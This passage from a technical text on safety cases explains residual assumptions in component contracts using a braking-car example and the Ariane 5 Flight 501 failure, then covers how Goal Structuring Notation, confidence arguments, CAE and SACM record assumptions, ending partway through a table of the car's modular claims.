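The gap between 53.8% and 8.5% is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Every proof needs a model, and one model may need several conditions, while a single sentence can cover a sensor. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad tag for abstraction may have absorbed statements about sensing or networks, and that their search probably favoured papers on modelling over studies of perception or deployment. They left out research on human interaction, scheduling and security. Conference papers have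 page limits, so an assumption missing from a paper may still appear in the engineers' own files. The counts cover only what researchers write down and don't measure how often an assumption turns out to be false.

### Five kinds of residual assumption

van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, divides statements about the world by how firmly they hold. Domain properties follow from natural laws. Domain hypotheses, such as that nobody uses a handbrake below −50°, may turn out to be false. Expectations prescribe what people or other parts of the world should do, and the machine cannot enforce them. For a safety case it is also useful to sort assumptions by the evidence that bears on them.

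| Kind | Example in the braking car | Evidence for it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical behaviour | On a dry road the brakes deliver 6 m/s² within 0.5 s | Brake tests with worn tyres, heavy loads and hot brakes | One dry-road stop that falls short |
| Platform and tools | The processor runs the program as the model describes | Hardware tests, a proof about the compiled code, a second proof checker | A run that the model excludes |
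| Sensing | In clear air the distance error is at most 2 m | Comparison with surveyed distances for many obstacles and kinds of light | One larger error in clear air |
| Other agents and people | The driver keeps to 20 m/s; the obstacle stays where it is | Traffic observation, records from cars in use | A faster driver, or a pedestrian who steps out |
| Fit between property and purpose | A car that meets the guarantee is safe enough in the situations it covers | Review by people who know the roads, trials of whole scenarios, accident reports | A run that meets the guarantee and is still dangerous |

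Claims about physical behaviour combine laws with measured values. The formula for stopping distance, v²/(2b), follows from the definition of constant deceleration and needs no testing, but the deceleration b depends on the tyre and the surface. On a very wet surface, a tyre may be unable to squeeze out the water under its tread. It then lifts off the surface, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains for aircraft, and loses some or all of its grip.

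The contract's assumption A usually omits the platform and the tools, because the M in M ∩ A ⊆ G is already a model of the program. Engineers can prove more about the platform and tools than about anything else in the table, as the seL4 developers did for their binary code. The evidence for what remains unproved also tends to be good. Jackson observes that engineers have built computers so carefully that a programmer can, in practice, rely on the manual's formal description.

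Assumptions about sensors can fail just when the system depends on them. In September 2008 a Learjet 60 ran off the runway at Columbia, South Carolina, during a rejected take-off, and four people died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2010), lists deficiencies in the thrust reversers' design among the safety issues. Damage, probably from tyre debris, had affected the signal indicating whether the aircraft was on the ground. The control logic changed to "air mode" and stowed the reversers, and the engines then pushed the aircraft forward at near take-off power. Trials of the signal on an undamaged aircraft would not have revealed this failure.

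Assumptions about people are also difficult because the system may change how people behave. Jackson requires W to describe the environment as it will be once the machine is operating, so W is partly a forecast. Drivers who trust an automatic brake may follow more closely or look away more often, and records from cars without the brake cannot show how much. Where an assumption is an expectation in van Lamsweerde's sense, the carmaker can also try to make it hold, with a warning, training or a speed limiter.

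Fit is the only kind of assumption in the table that can fail when all the others are true and the proof is correct. None of Li and colleagues' 14 tags covers it, because their formula ends at the operational guarantee and doesn't include whether that guarantee was the right one. Van Lamsweerde's example is an automatic handbrake that releases when the engine speeds up, because this normally means that the driver wants to leave. But the engine also speeds up when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that meets its specification could release the brake of a parked car. The emergency brake's guarantee has a similar gap, because a controller that brakes fully for every distant obstacle always stops in time, but the car behind may hit the braking car. Jackson, in *Engineering and Software Engineering*, sees good reason to think that most software failures are not caused by a program failing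 to meet its formal specification.

### Informal claims and weak claims

Proof cannot completely settle any of the claims in the table, and engineers often call such claims informal. "Informal" can describe how a claim is worded or how it is supported. Neither determines how likely the claim is to be true, so an informal claim is not necessarily a weak part of the safety case.

Stating an assumption formally does not provide evidence that it is true. A carmaker can use thousands of measured stops to support a claim in ordinary language, such as "These brakes slow this car by at least 6 m/s² on dry asphalt." An author can write "The readings in use follow the same distribution as the calibration data" in exact mathematical form without having collected any readings on a public road. Li and colleagues tried to put all 423 assumptions into symbols, which made them easier to compare but no better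 supported.

Precise wording matters for testing. According to Jackson, when a statement with undefined terms seems false, readers adjust their idea of what the terms mean instead of rejecting the statement. Someone could defend "The brakes perform adequately on normal roads" after the wet-road crash by replying that the road was not normal. But a failed test on a surface without visible water would refute the claim of 6 m/s² on such a surface. Precise wording cannot help with conditions that nobody thought to write down, and finding those takes other methods.

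A formal claim may also be stronger than the evidence for it. Suppose the carmaker tests the distance sensor on 3,000 independent approaches in clear air and never finds an error above 2 m. If more than one approach in 1,000 produced such an error, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be below 5%. This is good evidence that large errors are rare, if the test approaches resemble those the car will meet in use. But the proof assumes that they never happen. It still applies to approaches in which the error stays within 2 m, but the safety case needs a separate argument about the others.

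The carmaker can check the claim that the road will be dry against decades of weather records. These records are strong evidence that the claim is false on many days of the year in most places where people drive.

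## Ariane 5 Flight 501: an assumption that reuse made false

An assumption about a component's environment can hold for years and then become false because engineers move the component, unchanged, into a new system. This happened with Ariane 5, a European launcher that broke up on its first flight on 4 June 1996. The European Space Agency and the French space agency CNES appointed an Inquiry Board, which delivered its findings about six weeks after the flight. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives the Board's account of what happened.

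### The first forty seconds

The launcher carried two inertial reference systems with identical hardware and software. Each measured the launcher's orientation and movement with laser gyroscopes and accelerometers. One was active, and the on-board computer used its data to steer the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine. The other ran alongside it so that the computer could switch over immediately.

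The flight went normally until the back-up unit stopped, 36.7 s after the command to ignite the main engine and about 30 s after lift-off. The active unit stopped about 0.05 s later for the same reason and sent out diagnostic data, which the on-board computer treated as flight data. The computer then swung the nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The launcher turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, and about 39 s after the ignition command, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system.

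Both units had stopped while running software that the flight did not need. Before launch, an alignment function uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find north. On Ariane 4, the units switched to flight mode 9 s before ignition, and the function kept running for 50 s after the switch. This let the crew restart the countdown after a last-moment hold without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. The feature proved useful once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that both launchers would share software. On Ariane 5, flight mode began 3 s before ignition, so the function would have stopped 47 s after ignition, about ten seconds after the failure.

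The alignment function assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known position. After lift-off this is false, and the function treats the launcher's movement as sensor error. The same thing happened on every Ariane 4 flight with these units, but it did no harm because the results served no purpose after lift-off and remained small enough to store.

The software calculated the horizontal bias, BH, which indicates how precise the alignment is and depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. It calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, and converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so BH went out of range and the conversion raised an exception, the signal a program gives when it cannot complete an operation. The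 unit's specification required the processor to shut down after any exception.

### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers knew that conversions could overflow, and they had analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. To limit the load on the unit's computer, for which the project had set a maximum of 80%, they protected only four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Project partners at several contractual levels made this decision together.

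Lions confirms that the conclusion about BH was true for Ariane 4, because on that rocket's trajectory BH cannot reach the limit and stays below it with an adequate margin. But the conclusion was poorly supported. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that the designers had not fully understood which values BH could take if the alignment function ran after lift-off. The source code contained no reference to the reasons for the decision, and the volume of project documents effectively hid the assumption from outside reviewers.

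### The missing clause

The assumption and the guarantee that depended on it could have formed this contract:

- **Assumption:** on every trajectory that the launcher flies, BH stays between −32,768 and 32,767 for as long as the alignment function runs.
- **Guarantee:** the unit delivers correct data on orientation and movement throughout the flight.

Flight 501 broke the assumption, so the units did not violate this contract, just as the braking controller does not violate its contract on a wet road. The supplier had also followed its instructions when it designed the processor to shut down.

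People outside the supplier cannot yet use the clause about BH, because BH is an internal variable of the unit. A contract's assumption should concern the environment, which here means the launcher's horizontal velocity during the first 40 seconds of flight. The clause therefore divides into two claims. The first is that BH fits into 16 bits whenever the horizontal velocity stays below some limit, which the supplier could have established from the unit's equations. The second is that Ariane 5 stays below that limit. Only the trajectory's designers could establish that, so it was the responsibility of the prime contractor, which the Board calls the Industrial Architect. The specification supported neither claim, because it did not state the unit's operating restrictions and the partners had agreed to leave out the Ariane 5 trajectory.

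Obtaining the evidence would have cost little compared with a launcher. An engineer could have put the predicted trajectory through the alignment equations. Lions also describes a ground test in which a turntable reproduces the launcher's rotation while engineers feed the unit simulated accelerometer signals. According to the Board, this test would have exposed the fault. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the trajectory data from Flight 501 and reproduced the failure.

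The clause would have passed an Ariane 4 review but failed the first Ariane 5 review that compared it with the new trajectory. That should have been the review of the unit's specification, before anyone tested equipment. If the reviewers had missed the problem there, the remaining chances to catch it were the unit's qualification and, last, the simulation of complete flights.

The project did not carry this assumption over from Ariane 4 to the Ariane 5 specification or check it against the new trajectory, and it relied on a back-up unit that depended on the same assumption.

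A check against the Ariane 5 trajectory would have revealed the overflow even if nobody had written the limit down, but carrying the limit over would have helped only if someone had then made that check. Qualification of the flight control system had several levels, each meant to cover what the previous one could not. At the first level, the supplier tested the unit under conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but never with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. At the last level, engineers ran many simulated flights, but with software models in place of the two units.

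The project had originally intended to include the real units in these simulations and to feed them artificial signals. It changed this plan in 1992 for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified by their own tests.
- The electronics could not generate signals precise enough for the navigation software.
- Only a model, and not real equipment, could simulate the ways in which a unit might fail.
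- The units worked in steps of 1 ms and the simulation in steps of 6 ms, which complicated the connection.

The Board considered these arguments technically valid but saw a definite risk in treating the units as validated by their own qualification or by their use on Ariane 4. In contract terms, the simulation planners relied on the units' qualification to discharge an assumption that the qualification had never tested.

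The flights on Ariane 4 provided evidence about a different environment from Ariane 5's. Let A be the set of runs in which the assumption holds, E₄ the runs that Ariane 4's trajectories can produce, and E₅ the runs that Ariane 5's can produce. The Ariane 4 flights supported E₄ ⊆ A. Reusing the unit safely required E₅ ⊆ A, which those flights could support only to the extent that Ariane 5's trajectories resembled Ariane 4's.

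The carmaker would make the same mistake by fitting its braking controller, unchanged, to a faster model. Suppose thousands of cars have used the controller for ten years at up to 20 m/s without hitting a stationary obstacle, and the new model travels at 30 m/s. The new model needs 15 + 75 = 90 m to stop, but the controller triggers braking at a sensor reading of 46 m, when only 44 m may be left. With 44 m left, the car would hit the obstacle at about 23 m/s. The ten-year record is accurate but covers only speeds up to 20 m/s.

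### Two units with one assumption

A back-up unit protects against a fault that affects only one unit, such as a broken component. In that case, it makes sense to switch off the faulty unit and use the other. Lions traces the decision to shut down the processor to a habit in the Ariane programme of considering only random hardware failures of this kind. On Flight 501 the hardware of both units was working. They ran the same program on nearly the same measurements, so BH went out of range in both, and the exception-handling rule switched off both.

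Relying on a back-up thus assumed that whatever stopped one unit would not also stop the other. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, points out that the designers left this assumption implicit. A system with n units can survive f failures only if no single fault can make all n fail in the same way. Le Lann argues that engineers must either prove that the common design contains no such fault or use units of different designs. He accepts that more identical units would not have saved Flight 501. Likewise, a second copy of the braking controller in the faster car would trigger full braking at the same 46 m.

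A different design would have helped only if it lacked the same limit. Two suppliers working from a specification that omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory could both have chosen a format too small for BH.

Le Lann also identifies an unstated assumption in the on-board computer, which treated the active unit's diagnostic data as flight data. He argues that the designers should have given the computer a separate task for error messages. He concedes that this would not have saved the flight, because both units had stopped supplying correct data.

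The Board recommended that no sensor should ever stop sending its best available data. For the inertial units, this would have meant adding a second contract with a weaker assumption and a weaker guarantee, under which the unit keeps sending its best estimate of the launcher's orientation even if BH is out of range. Together, the two contracts would have covered the Ariane 5 trajectory as well. The alignment result was useless in flight, so losing it need not have affected the estimate. But to write the second contract, the designers would have had to accept that the software might be wrong. According to Lions, they held that "software should be considered correct until it is shown to be at fault", and the Board favoured the opposite view.

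### Would a contract have prevented the loss?

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, call the failure a "reuse specification error". They argue that the routine that converted the horizontal bias should have begun with a precondition stating the largest value it could accept. They say that a language and method with such contracts would probably have avoided the crash, and they describe three ways the precondition might have helped. The program could have checked it automatically during testing. It could also have checked it in flight, although Jézéquel and Meyer doubt that the limits on computing time would have allowed this. Most importantly, in their view, the precondition would have been part of the documentation, and any competent quality team would have checked every call of the routine against it.

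Checking the precondition in flight would not have helped Flight 501 unless the project had also changed its rule for handling exceptions. A violated precondition raises an exception, and the specification required the processor to shut down after any exception.

The argument about documentation is better. Garlington (1997), who had worked on flight control software for fighter aircraft, replied to it in detail in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"*. He argues that the precondition works as documentation only if every one of several steps succeeds. Someone must write the clause, although the engineers thought an overflow improbable, and write it correctly. People who understand the whole launcher must then read it, even though senior system engineers often prefer documents in English to source code. They must also study it closely among a great many other clauses and have the trajectory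 data. The supplier's reviewers did not have the data in their specification. The prime contractor's reviewers could have obtained it, but their company had taken part in the decision to leave it out of the specification.

Garlington argues that a programmer might get the clause wrong, and cites as evidence the precondition that Jézéquel and Meyer themselves propose. It applies to an integer because they describe the original value as a 64-bit integer, but the Board identifies it as a floating-point number. The overflow would therefore have happened before the program reached the check. The precondition also sets no lower bound, so a large negative value would pass. Both faults are easy to repair, but two experts on contracts made them despite having the accident report.

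Garlington shows that writing the clause would not have been enough. He also suggests that reviewers would probably have passed over it, but this is conjecture, because they never saw such a clause. A reviewer needs a trajectory to properly approve a limit that must hold "on every trajectory flown", so the clause would at least have given someone a reason to ask for the missing data. The Board's view on this point is close to Jézéquel and Meyer's. Lions writes that a declaration of the unit's limitations should be mandatory for critical equipment and would have helped to identify the conflict with the Ariane 5 trajectory. Such a declaration is the assumption half of a contract, and it can be written in an ordinary specification. Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, later explained that the article was not meant to say that using Eiffel alone would have avoided the fault.

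Garlington also argues that the project did not need contracts to find this fault, because a test of the integrated system would have found it with the code unchanged. This claim has the strongest evidence of any in the dispute, since simulations after the flight reproduced the failure. But the project had considered such a test and dropped it, partly because it regarded the units as already qualified. A contract stating an assumption that had not yet been verified for Ariane 5 would have been a good argument for keeping the test.

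Nuseibeh (1997), in *Ariane 5*, collects explanations he had heard from other researchers, who blamed the programming, design, requirements, testing or management. He considers all of them valid and adds inadequate risk management. He argues that the decision to leave BH unprotected was correct when the engineers made it and became wrong when the requirements changed, but nobody reviewed it. The Board's findings support only part of this, because although the decision was harmless on Ariane 4, the engineers seem to have made it without working out which values BH could reach. Nuseibeh's account still explains why a single review at the start of a project is not enough. It does not explain how a team would know which of its thousands of old decisions a new trajectory affects, though he allows that more precise specifications could have helped to show this.

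Le Lann places the cause in system engineering, the work of dividing a system into parts and specifying each one. He argues that programmers could not determine how large BH could become, because it depends on horizontal velocity, which follows from physics and the chosen trajectory. If a chip had done the same 16-bit conversion, the launcher would have failed in the same way, and investigators would have called it a hardware error. The argument is convincing about who had to supply the velocity limit, but less convincing as a criticism of the Board, which Le Lann accuses of blaming poor software engineering. The Board did attribute the failure to errors in the specification and design of the software, but it also recommended adding trajectory data to specifications, testing the complete system and giving the partners clearer responsibilities.

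In a later article, *The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, Le Lann attributes the failure to a single omission: nobody specified that Ariane 5 did not need alignment after lift-off. He argues that Flight 501 was the only flight of an imaginary launcher halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5. The overflow could not have happened with the alignment function switched off, but a protected conversion would also have prevented the loss, as would a unit that continued to send data after an exception. The omission is the earliest cause in the chain of events he traces, but not the only one.

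His proposal does have an advantage over a better-written clause, because if the alignment function does not run after lift-off, the guarantee no longer depends on BH during the flight and nobody has to find evidence about it. According to Le Lann, the function was switched off after lift-off on the next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503. The Board's first recommendation was to make this change and, more generally, to run no software in flight that the flight does not need. For the remaining software, it asked the project to identify every implicit assumption about the values equipment supplies and to check each against the restrictions on that equipment's use.

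## Recording assumptions and context in Goal Structuring Notation

The Ariane partners had a reason for leaving BH unprotected, but nobody recorded it where a later reviewer would look. Many safety-case writers now record such reasons and conditions in *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN), a standard graphical notation in which claims are called goals. GSN began at the University of York in the early 1990s. A volunteer group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) maintains the standard, which is now in version 3 (SCSC, *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard*, 2021). *OntoGSN* (Bueno Momčilović, 2025) puts that version into a form that software can query, and the paper's January 2026 revision still builds on version 3.

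### Six elements and two relations

| Element | Symbol | Content | Example in the braking car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | One claim | The car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | How the goals below support the goal above | Argument over the contracts of the controller, perception system and brakes |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to evidence | Brake test report |
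| Context | Rectangle with rounded ends | A reference or statement that readers need to interpret the argument | Public roads in the countries of sale |
| Assumption | Oval marked A | A statement left without support | The road is dry |
| Justification | Oval marked J | A reason for choosing this claim or strategy | Machine-checked proofs confirm the rule for composing contracts |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. *SupportedBy*, with a solid arrowhead, runs from a goal to a strategy, a solution or other goals, and from a strategy to goals. The author uses it to claim that the items below are enough to establish the goal above. *InContextOf*, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, assumption or justification. The diagram records only what its author asserts, and SCSC warns that using GSN does not make an argument true.

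The arrows may not form a loop, so a goal cannot support itself, even indirectly. This affects components that rely on one another, such as the speed controller and the sensor that blurs at high speed. The diagram cannot show "the speed stays within its limit" and "the error stays within its limit" as two goals that support each other. Both contracts have to go beneath a single goal, that neither limit is ever exceeded, and the induction over time explains why they are enough to support it.

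### What an assumption element commits its author to

The standard defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". No SupportedBy arrow may start from an assumption, so no goal or solution can support it. The author still asserts that the statement is true.

An assumption in GSN makes a stronger claim than an assumption in a contract. The braking proof establishes only A ⇒ G, so the safety case also needs A to be true to establish G. An author who puts A in an oval asserts it without offering evidence. If A is false, the goal above it is unsupported, even if every test report in the diagram is sound.

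The standard is not entirely consistent about assumptions. Under its formal definitions, a goal with an assumption attached holds "in a context where the assumption A1 is true", which one could read as only a condition. Its guidance for authors describes an assumption as a proposition that the author asserts as true. A carmaker needs the second reading to conclude anything about cars that people will drive in all weathers, because the first leaves open whether the assumption is true.

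An assumption also applies to the whole argument beneath the element it is attached to, without being repeated there, whereas a justification applies only to its own element. If "the road is dry" is attached to the top goal of a safety case, every branch may rely on it, including branches about steering or tyre wear. An engineer reviewing one of those branches, perhaps many pages further down, has to trace the arrows back up to find the assumption. SCSC asks authors to put only one assumption in each assumption element, so the car's four residual assumptions need four ovals.

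### The dry road in four forms

The same condition can appear in a safety case in several ways, and each gives a reviewer something different to work with.

| Form | Wording | What a reviewer can challenge | What a reviewer cannot challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption | "The road is dry" | Its truth, with evidence from elsewhere | The author's evidence, because there is none |
| Context | "Dry road: a paved surface without visible water, snow or ice" | Whether the definition is clear, and whether it suits the claim | Whether the roads are dry |
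| Goal with evidence | "The road is dry whenever people drive the car", with weather records beneath | The claim, the records, and the step from one to the other | Nothing, in principle |
| Limit on use | "The car exceeds 16 m/s only on dry roads" | Whether anything enforces the limit, and whether the car is safe within it | The car's behaviour beyond the limit |

Version 3 of the GSN standard allows a reviewer to draw a challenge, which is a dashed arrow from a counter-claim or counter-evidence (a *defeater*) to any element or relation. A reviewer with rainfall records could therefore challenge the assumption directly and mark its oval with a cross. However, whoever doubts an assumption has to find the evidence against it.

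Definitions, such as Jackson's designations, belong in context elements. The standard lists "normal" among the words that authors must define in verifiable terms, so "normal roads" would need a context element to define it. SCSC also warns against using context for statements that are part of the argument. Its example is a claim about a system's failure rate, with "System X has no common mode failures" attached as context. Both that statement and "the road is dry" should be assumptions.

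A context element can also restrict the claim to dry roads. The claim may then be true despite a crash in the rain, but a reviewer can still object that it covers too little. The standard's example of an overly narrow argument is one that the system is safe on Tuesdays.

Suppose the condition is written as a goal, "roads are always dry", but weather records show that they are dry for only 85% of the hours in which people drive. The evidence contradicts the goal, and the standard advises the author to weaken the claim to fit the evidence, then work back up and revise every claim that depends on it. The top goal becomes "the car stops before a stationary obstacle during 85% of driving hours", which few regulators would accept. The diagram with the oval described the same car but did not show this limitation.

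A reviewer also has to challenge the right part of the argument. If an author cites an accurate report of dry-road brake tests to support a claim about wet roads, the fault lies in the SupportedBy arrow from the claim to the report. SCSC notes that people can easily challenge valid evidence when they should challenge how the author used it.

GSN has no symbol for a limit on use, so the author must express the limit through other elements. The carmaker could fit a rain sensor that lowers the car's top speed on wet roads to 16 m/s, at which 4 m/s² of braking is enough. The safety case then needs goals stating that the sensor recognises wet roads, that the limiter acts before the car meets an obstacle, and that the tyres deliver 4 m/s² in rain. Engineers can test all of these, although ice would still make the last one false. If the limit appears only in the owner's manual, the safety case needs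 evidence that drivers obey it. Carmakers set out such limits more fully in an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which an automated system is designed to operate. If the author writes the limit as context and adds no goal about enforcement, it only restricts the claim.

### When an assumption should become a goal

An assumption element gives a reviewer nothing to inspect, so it is suitable only where an inspection would not change anyone's mind. This suggests a rule. A statement should be a goal if both of these are true:

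- The claim above it could fail if the statement were false.
- An informed reader can describe a realistic situation, within the stated use, in which it is false.

The assumption that the road is dry meets both conditions, as the wet-road crash showed. So do the other three residual assumptions, since drivers speed, pedestrians step out and fog forms.

By contrast, a tyre's grip depends on gravity, so the brake tests assume that gravity is the same where people drive the car as at the test track. Gravity varies by about half a percent over the Earth's surface, which could reduce braking from 6 to about 5.97 m/s². The car still stops in time as long as it brakes at more than about 5.88 m/s², so this assumption can stay in an oval.

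The rule applies whether or not the author has any evidence. In GSN, a hollow diamond marks a goal as undeveloped, meaning that it still lacks an argument. An assumption also has nothing beneath it, but its oval implies that the author does not intend to argue for it. If another team is responsible for the evidence, the goal can refer to that team's module of the argument.

The second condition limits this process, which could otherwise continue forever because the evidence for every new goal rests on further assumptions. The carmaker's weather records, for example, assume that the rain gauges worked, but gauges can be checked against each other, and eventually no informed reader will be able to describe a realistic failure that matters.

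A more serious weakness is that the rule depends on what people can imagine. The Ariane engineers did not expect BH to overflow, so they would have answered no to the second question. Someone other than the author should therefore answer that question, and answer it again whenever the system or its use changes. "BH stays within 16 bits" needed to be a goal for Ariane 5, even if it was a reasonable assumption for Ariane 4.

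### What "context" can mean

Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context and Its Role in Assurance Argument*, analysed how people define and use GSN's context element. He found contradictions and vagueness, and concluded that the definitions can be interpreted in several ways. He argued that if readers do not share an understanding of how context affects the main safety claim, they may place too much confidence in that claim. He proposed a more precise definition.

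Version 3 of the standard, published seven years later, still uses context for several purposes. A context element may define a term, refer to a document or constrain the scope of a claim. The standard also says that a contextual statement "makes an assertion in the argument structure".

Suppose a context element containing only the words "dry roads" is attached to the goal that the car stops before a stationary obstacle, and the car then hits one in the rain. A reader who takes the element as a limit on scope will conclude that the goal covers only dry roads and is still true. A reader who takes it as an assertion will conclude that the carmaker wrongly expected the roads to be dry. Because the wording allows both interpretations, a sales department could choose whichever suits it.

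The same difficulty affects hazard lists, which appear in almost every safety case. An author argues that the system is safe because the design deals with every hazard, and attaches "hazard list" as context. This may mean only that "every hazard" refers to the items on the list, or it may mean that the list is complete, which is a much stronger and often doubtful claim. A diagram in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, separates the two meanings by showing the list as a context element and adding an assumption that all hazards are "completely and correctly identified".

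### Giving the reasons for belief a place of their own

Separating the elements makes the assumption visible but leaves it unsupported. Hawkins and Kelly's group proposed supporting it in a second argument, called a *confidence argument*, which explains why anyone should believe the *safety argument*. The safety argument contains the claims about the system and its hazards. The group objected that existing safety cases mixed the two, which made them long and rambling and let weak points go unnoticed.

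An *assurance claim point*, a small black square on an arrow, shows where a confidence argument applies. The argument may concern the step from subgoals to a goal, the use of a piece of evidence, or the use of a context or assumption. According to Hawkins and colleagues, each confidence argument must give grounds for believing the assertion, identify the remaining gaps in knowledge, and show that these gaps are too small to cause concern. An argument about context must also show that the information is appropriate at that point and free from flaws.

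SCSC adopted claim points in version 3 of the GSN standard and illustrates them with an imaginary insulin pump, whose safety argument uses the design documents as context. One gap is that a patient may have altered the pump, in which case the documents no longer describe it. The confidence argument addresses this gap with two claims, that nobody has reported tampering and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. The second claim gives much stronger support, because patients who alter their pumps have little reason to report it.

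Claim points fit assumptions less well. The standard defines an assumption as unsubstantiated, yet a claim point on its arrow lets an author substantiate it elsewhere. In the pump example, an argument on the arrow covers whether the information is appropriate there, and an argument on the element itself covers whether the information is trustworthy. But an author can place a claim point only on elements that refer to a document or other artefact, which an assumption does not, so there is no obvious place to argue that the assumption is true. SCSC acknowledges that version 3 does not clearly explain how its new features interact with each other and with the older guidance.

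Under the same proposal, everything in the safety argument should have a direct role in the chain of causes that leads to a hazard. Rain reduces grip and so helps to cause the collision, so the claim that the road is dry belongs in the safety argument, as a goal, rather than in the confidence argument. The confidence argument should deal with matters such as whether the testers measured the water on the track correctly. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* adds similar points that connect the design-time argument to separate arguments about operation. The carmaker could use one of these points for the claim that drivers obey a limit in the manual.

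Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), another notation for assurance cases, handles such conditions differently. In the version that Rushby (2024) summarises, each step of an argument has a parent claim, one or more subclaims and usually a *side-claim*, which states what must be true for the subclaims to establish the parent. With subclaims p₁ to pₙ, side-claim s and parent claim c, the step has the form

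(p₁ ∧ … ∧ pₙ ∧ s) ⇒ c

For the car, the subclaims could be that the three components meet their contracts. The side-claim s could be that the composed contract's assumptions hold wherever people drive the car. Because s is a claim, it can have its own argument and evidence, and a reviewer can ask for them. This agrees with Rushby's earlier view of assumptions. CAE still allows an author to mark a claim as an assumption, so a side-claim can be left without argument or evidence, like an assumption in a GSN oval.

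The Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM), an Object Management Group specification for storing assurance cases as data, gives every assertion a declared status, such as asserted, needing support, assumed, axiomatic or defeated. An assumption is then an ordinary claim with the status "assumed". To turn it into a supported claim, an author changes the status and adds evidence, whereas in GSN the author has to replace the oval with a rectangle and the hollow arrow with a solid one. Relationships can have a status too. SCSC's *GSN Metamodel Specification* (2021), which relates GSN to SACM, notes that SACM treats "AssertedContext" as a relationship. An author can therefore record separately that a hazard list exists and that its use at this point in the argument is only assumed.

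Software can list every claim with the status "assumed", but a person still has to ask whether each one is true. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, argues that better process would improve safety cases more than new notations and tools. He worries about confirmation bias and about safety cases that teams write as paperwork after finishing the design. In his method, authors look for ways the system may be unsafe. For the braking car, this would mean asking about rain before choosing the 46 m trigger.

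## Turning contracts into parts of a safety argument

To build a GSN argument from the braking car's contracts, someone has to decide which parts of each contract become goals, who must support each goal, and where the argument about one component connects to the argument about another. McGeorge and Glomsrud, of the Norwegian certification company DNV, propose a procedure for this in *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). It adapts an earlier method by Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina.

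### A module for each component and each link

The procedure starts with a diagram of contracts, including one for the complete system. Each contract lists its assumptions separately and has one guarantee. An arrow runs from a statement in one contract to an assumption in another if the statement is enough to establish it. In the car, one arrow runs from the perception system's guarantee that the distance error is at most 2 m to the controller's assumption of the same limit. McGeorge and Glomsrud call this link a refinement because the statement must be at least as strong as the assumption.

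The safety argument then has one module for each component, including the complete system, and one for each arrow. In a component module, specialists take the contract's assumptions as given and argue that the guarantee follows, so the brake supplier has to show what the brakes do on a dry road but not how often roads are dry. In a refinement module, they argue from the statement at the start of an arrow to the assumption at its end. In both kinds of module, they can use whatever arguments are normal in their field, such as test reports for brakes and a proof for the controller.

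In Nešić and colleagues' method, a component's guarantee may support the system's guarantee directly. The system's module must then include the argument for that link, and anyone who replaces the component must review the whole module. McGeorge and Glomsrud instead give the system's contract an extra assumption, which for the car would be that some component stops it before the obstacle. If the carmaker buys a different controller, the car's module stays the same, and only the controller's module and its links change.

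McGeorge and Glomsrud also keep contract theory out of the modules, whereas Nešić and colleagues' argument patterns refer to theorems and definitions that few brake engineers know. In McGeorge and Glomsrud's procedure, specialists draw and check the diagram, and the safety case cites it as evidence. This makes the modules easier to read, but the theory cannot show that the contracts include everything that matters, and they leave that judgement to experts in each field. Their worked example is abstract, and they report no measurements of how much effort the procedure saves.

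GSN forbids loops, so components that rely on each other, such as the speed controller and the sensor that blurs at high speed, must share a module.

### The claims for the braking car

The car needs four component modules and seven refinement modules. Two of the refinement modules connect the suppliers' guarantees to the controller's assumptions, and one connects the controller's guarantee to the car's extra assumption. The other four pass the car's own assumptions to its components, two to the controller and one each to the perception system and the brakes. Four claims about the world remain at the system's boundary.

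| Part of the argument | Claim | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | If its assumptions hold, the car stops before the obstacle | Machine-checked proof; tests that the program matches the model | Controller team |
| Perception | With visibility of at least 60 m, the distance error is at most 2 m for any obstacle within 60 m | Comparison with surveyed distances | Sensor supplier |
| Brakes | On a dry road, they deliver 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of the order, until standstill | Track tests | Brake supplier |
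| Car | If its assumptions hold, the car stops before the obstacle | A one-step deduction; tests of the whole car | Carmaker |
| Perception → controller | The 2 m limit applies to the distance that the controller uses | Interface review; recordings of both signals | Carmaker's integration team |
| Brakes → controller | The 0.5 s covers everything between the order and the braking | Timing measurements in the car | Carmaker's integration team |
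| Controller → car | "Stops before the obstacle" means the same in both contracts | Review of definitions | Carmaker's integration team |
| Car → components (four links) | Speed, obstacle, visibility and "dry" mean the same in both contracts | Review of definitions | Carmaker's integration team |
| Boundary: speed | The car travels at 20 m/s or less | Tests of a speed limiter, or records from cars in use | Carmaker |
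| Boundary: obstacle | The obstacle is stationary, and the car approaches it from more than 60 m away | Traffic observation; accident reports | Carmaker |
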